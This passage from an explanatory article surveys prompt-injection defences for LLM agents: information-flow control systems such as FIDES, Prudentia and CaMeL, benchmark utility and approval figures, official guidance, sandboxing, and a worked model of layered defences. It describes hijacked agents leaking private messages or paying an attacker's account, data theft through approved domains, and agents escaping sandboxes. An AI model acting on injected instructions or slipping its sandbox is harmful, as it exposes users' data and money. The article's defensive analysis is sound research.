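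Some of the refusals were intended. Several Banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and code blocks the resulting payment because anyone could have written the file. Others were avoidable. In one Slack task, the user named the channel, but GPT-4o looked up the list of channels anyway. That made its context untrusted and blocked the rest of the task.

Even with checks on, FIDES did worse than the basic planner in Travel, scoring 41% to the planner's 73% when both used GPT-4o. The policies allow many of the travel tools in an untrusted context, so hiding the text gained nothing and made the tasks harder.

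### Counting approvals as well as failures

Kolluri and colleagues, some of whom also developed FIDES, argue that such comparisons are unfair to deterministic defences. The comparisons count a task as failed if the defence blocks a call, but they let the undefended agent do anything without asking. Many agents ask a person before they do anything consequential. For instance, GitHub Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code runs read-only tools by itself but asks the user to approve other calls. If users already approve these calls one by one, information-flow control can save them work, because the agent has to ask only when a call breaks a policy.

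They measure this in two ways. The approval load is the total number of approvals across all the tasks the agent completes. TCR@*k* is the share of tasks the agent completes with at most *k* approvals each, so TCR@0 is the share it completes alone and TCR@∞ is the share it completes if somebody approves everything.

They also built a new agent, Prudentia, on top of FIDES, and presented it in February 2026. It differs from FIDES in three ways:

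- Its planning model knows the policy for each tool and the current context label, so it can look for a plan that breaks no rule.
- Before it reads the contents of a variable, it has to explain why it needs to and which calls it will make next.
- It can ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted text, after which code treats the text as trusted.

Endorsement helps most when one text leads to many actions. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls. But a user who overlooks an injection in that email approves it too.

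The results below are for AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, averaged over five runs.

| Agent | o3-mini: TCR@∞ | o3-mini: approvals | o3-mini: TCR@0 | GPT-5: TCR@∞ | GPT-5: approvals | GPT-5: TCR@0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, asks before every consequential call | 62.5% | 48.2 | 24.3% | 72.3% | 52.0 | 35.1% |
| Basic with policy checks | 62.5% | 32.4 | 35.5% | 72.3% | 40.4 | 43.4% |
| FIDES | 64.3% | 18.8 | 50.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 | 57.1% |
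| Prudentia | 69.8% | 16.4 | 59.1% | 80.0% | 7.3 | 72.7% |

Kolluri and colleagues' main finding is that information-flow control cuts approvals by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6 at the same rate of task completion. This range comes from o3-mini, with the lower figure for the basic agent with policy checks (48.2 ÷ 32.4) and the higher one for FIDES (48.2 ÷ 18.8). With GPT-5, both agents cut approvals by a factor of only about 1.3 compared with the basic agent. With GPT-4o, FIDES needed far fewer approvals but completed 56.3% of tasks instead of 72.2%.

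Prudentia cut approvals by a factor of 2.9 on o3-mini and about seven on GPT-5. A GPT-5 user would give roughly one approval for every eleven completed tasks, down from three for every four. Without any approvals, Prudentia completed 72.7% of tasks on GPT-5, about as many as the basic agent did with unlimited approvals. So on this benchmark, a recent model with a planner that knows the rules recovered nearly all of the lost utility.

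This improvement depends on a capable model. On GPT-4o, Prudentia completed 42.5% of tasks on its own, compared with 50.3% for FIDES, and cost about twice as much, at 4.7 cents per task.

The researchers also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark for agents that use a web browser. Injections diverted the basic agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the website. None diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals and completed at least as many user tasks as the basic agent. WASP suits this design well because its two user tasks, posting a comment and upvoting a post, are data-independent.

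FIDES compares less favourably with an agent that never asks for approval. Some users accept the risk of running such an agent with a guard model. For them, FIDES removes no interruptions and adds one whenever it refuses a call.

### Approval and its fatigue

Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person rejects every malicious call, which is why no attack succeeds against any of their four agents on AgentDojo, including the basic one. Real users are less reliable, and the researchers cite studies of computer security and medical alerts that found the fatigue Willison expected. Approval is therefore a probabilistic defence, because code can guarantee that the agent asks but not that the user answers correctly.

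Users should be more likely to consider each request properly when there are fewer of them, although Kolluri and colleagues didn't test this on people. They also warn that an attacker may be able to influence what the request shows. If the Project X assistant asks the user to approve an email to "the manager's new address", the stranger may have supplied that description. The researchers suggest showing the data's origin and labels, which the attacker can't change.

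In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, Ross McKerchar advises running safe, frequent actions automatically and reserving approvals for rare, irreversible ones. He also wants each approval to apply to one specific request, for example through a fingerprint check on the user's device, so that an agent can't simulate or reuse it. Such a check proves that the user approved the request, but not that they understood it.

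### Open-ended tasks

AgentDojo suits agents that plan in advance. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) count only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as needing replanning along the way. Costa and colleagues classify 20 tasks as data-dependent, probably a higher count because an agent can handle some of these by including a branch in its initial plan.

In AgentDyn, all 60 user tasks need replanning. They take 7.1 steps on average, twice as many as AgentDojo's, and involve more tools and applications. Each task includes at least one helpful third-party instruction, such as a notice on a checkout page that the customer must log in first, so an agent that ignores all third-party instructions will fail.

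The table shows some of the results with GPT-4o and AgentDojo's static important-message attack.

| Defence | Clean utility | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Protect AI | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
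| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL completed no tasks because it writes its whole program before it reads anything. Progent's LLM made mistakes when assigning permissions among so many tools, and these built up until it had blocked nearly every useful tool. DRIFT kept more utility because its validator can accept departures from the plan.

Guard models reduced task completion on open-ended tasks just as much as deterministic defences did. Protect AI's detector and PIGuard couldn't distinguish helpful instructions from injections, so the agent completed hardly any tasks. Prompt Guard 2 had little effect on task completion without an attack, but when it detected an injection it discarded the whole tool result, including information that the task required.

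Meta SecAlign had the best balance, with 55.0% clean utility and an ASR of 9.0%. The model it derives from, Llama 3.3 70B, completed 10.0% of tasks and had an ASR of 11.9%. Training against injections is unlikely to explain such a large gain in utility by itself. The original model's ASR may be low partly because it was unable to carry out the attacker's tasks.

These results need some caution, partly because Li and colleagues include developers of PIGuard and DRIFT. They also told every agent to finish its tasks without asking the user for confirmation, because agents that stopped to ask scored badly. Some of the failed tasks might therefore have succeeded if a user had been able to approve an action or two. Not every rule-based system drops to zero utility on AgentDyn, since ROPE lost only a few points in AutoDojo's tests.

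AgentDojo and AgentDyn are near opposite ends of the range of utility loss. An assistant that mostly files expenses or sends reports will lose about as much utility as the AgentDojo figures suggest, while one that handles whatever arrives in an inbox will be closer to the AgentDyn figures.

### What official guidance recommends

According to Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said in December 2025 that defenders can at best make prompt injection less likely or less harmful. Probabilistic defences mainly make it less likely, while deterministic ones mainly limit the harm, so this position favours using both.

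Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* recommends the same combination and tells developers to assume that some injections will succeed. Its probabilistic layers include Prompt Shields, Spotlighting, monitoring for departures from the expected task, and "critic agents" that review inputs and outputs. Its deterministic layers include information-flow control and minimal, short-lived permissions. User approval is the last line of defence. Microsoft acknowledges that the layers add complexity, delay and false alarms, and that each application needs its own mix.

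The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, put more emphasis on controlling tool calls. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* describes their joint guidance. Their top priority is to refuse every tool call by default and allow only those that a policy permits. They name two existing programs that can evaluate such policies, Cedar and Open Policy Agent. They want high-impact actions referred to a person, however confident the system is. They also want code to filter data by the user's permissions before the model receives it, because the model can't reveal records it never received.

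Refusing by default protects against the use of tools and actions that nobody considered. It protects less against misuse of tools the agent needs, such as the Project X assistant's email tool, unless the policy also restricts the arguments passed to them.

Meta's Agents Rule of Two is simpler. As McKerchar summarises it, an agent should do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems, and change anything outside itself. The Project X assistant does all three. The company could bring it into line in one of these ways:

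- Let it read only authenticated internal email.
- Give it a separate inbox with nothing private in it.
- Let it write a draft, and leave the user to send it.

Code can enforce any of these limits, and a developer can apply the rule without labelling data. But the rule is coarse, since the first option excludes all outside email, even harmless messages, and the second still lets a hijacked assistant send spam in the user's name. FIDES applies a similar idea more flexibly, because code restricts the agent only after the agent has read something untrusted or private.

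### What vendors enforce in code

Vendors mostly rely on controls around the agent rather than labels on its data. A common control is a sandbox, in which the operating system limits the files and network addresses a program can reach. Another is a filter on outgoing network traffic.

ZenML's *Containment Architectures for AI Agents Across Product Lines* summarises an account that Anthropic published in May 2026. Anthropic combines sandboxes, virtual machines and limits on outgoing traffic with system prompts and classifiers, in a mix that varies by product. In Claude Code, the operating system can enforce limits on file and network access, but McKerchar notes that the user has to switch this on.

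According to Kolluri and colleagues, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, asks for confirmation before consequential actions such as destructive file operations. Codex also has a web version that runs on remote machines. McKerchar prefers this version to a sandbox on the user's own computer because it separates the agent more strongly from the user's files.

Sandboxes stop an agent from reaching things it doesn't need but, like other rules, they can't prevent misuse of the things it does need. In one incident that Anthropic reported, data was stolen through approved domains. The traffic filter worked correctly, since the policy allowed those destinations. McKerchar adds that agents have escaped from sandboxes.

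For sensitive services, he recommends a fixed tool that runs in a separate process. The process holds the password and the web address, and the agent can only choose the tool and fill in a few parameters. A hijacked agent can't send the password elsewhere because it never has it. The agent also can't use the service in ways the developer didn't foresee.

### Have mainstream products adopted CaMeL-style designs?

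McKerchar wrote in 2026 that no mainstream agent product had adopted CaMeL or the dual-LLM pattern. He named Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI. Gemini CLI is on the list even though it is a Google product and Google DeepMind researchers designed CaMeL.

Microsoft's releases narrow this claim but don't overturn it. In May 2026, Microsoft released a version of FIDES as an experimental feature of a developer toolkit. Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* also describes prototypes that use information-flow control and are based on GitHub Copilot CLI, a terminal coding agent. A company can therefore build such an agent with a mainstream toolkit, but neither release shows that a widely used finished product has the design built in.

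One explanation, based on the utility figures, is that plans fixed in advance suit coding agents badly, because their work is open-ended. An agent may have to read an error message before it can decide what to try next. Vendors may also see little pressure to accept the loss of utility. McKerchar writes that the best-known attacks are still research demonstrations, although he cites a Google study that found a 32% rise in malicious injections on public web pages between November 2025 and February 2026.

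### How a guard model and an enforced rule combine

For a given kind of harm, the chance that an injection succeeds is roughly

*P* = *m* × *h* × *a*

- *m* is the share of injections that the guard model misses.
- *h* is the chance that the agent follows an injection that reaches it.
- *a* is 1 if the policy allows the harmful action and 0 if it forbids it.

A better guard reduces *P* for every kind of harm but never to zero, while a rule reduces it to zero for the harms it forbids and doesn't change it for the others.

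Suppose 1,000 emails containing injections reach users of an assistant like the one in the Project X example. In 600 of them, the attacker is trying to obtain a private message. In 300, the attacker wants the assistant to put a false claim in a summary. In the other 100, the attacker has put their own account number in a bill that the user will ask the assistant to pay. The guard misses 20% of injections, and the agent follows 10% of those that reach it. The rule forbids email to outsiders but allows payments to an account named in a bill, because the company wants the assistant to pay bills.

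| Defence | Private message stolen | False summary | Wrong account paid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 |
| Guard only | 12 | 6 | 2 | 20 |
| Rule only | 0 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Both | 0 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Guard only, adaptive attacker | 54 | 27 | 9 | 90 |
| Both, adaptive attacker | 0 | 27 | 9 | 36 |

In the last two rows, the attacker has learned to get past the guard, which now misses 90% of attacks, within the range that Nasr and colleagues found for such models. The private messages are still safe despite this.

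An attacker can also adapt to the rule. If all 1,000 emails aimed at a false summary or a wrong payment, the rule alone would stop none of the 100 successful attacks, while the original guard would reduce them to 20. The invented proportions in this example therefore matter less than which harms each layer covers.

| Harm | Guard model | Enforced rule |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sends a private message to an outsider because of an injection | Sometimes prevents it | Prevents it |
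| The agent sends private data to the wrong person by mistake, with no attack | No protection | Prevents it, if the labels are right |
| An injection puts a false claim into a summary | Sometimes prevents it | No protection |
| The agent pays an attacker's account named in a doctored bill | Rarely prevents it, if the bill looks ordinary | Prevents it only by refusing such payments or asking the user |
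| The agent misunderstands the user and deletes the wrong file | No protection | No protection, if the user's task permits deletion |

Users can cover some of the gaps in the last two rows. If the assistant asked them to confirm every new payee, and they noticed nine in ten wrong accounts, the two wrong payments that get past both layers would fall to 0.2 on average. The company would have to keep other confirmation requests rare enough that users keep noticing wrong accounts.

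The losses in utility from the layers also combine. If false alarms from the guard spoil 10% of ordinary tasks and the rule blocks 20%, and the two are independent, the agent can complete at most 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the tasks it could do before. When the rule already forbids the worst outcome, the guard can raise an alert instead of stopping the task. Its false alarms then spoil fewer tasks, but some of the false summaries it would have blocked will reach the manager.
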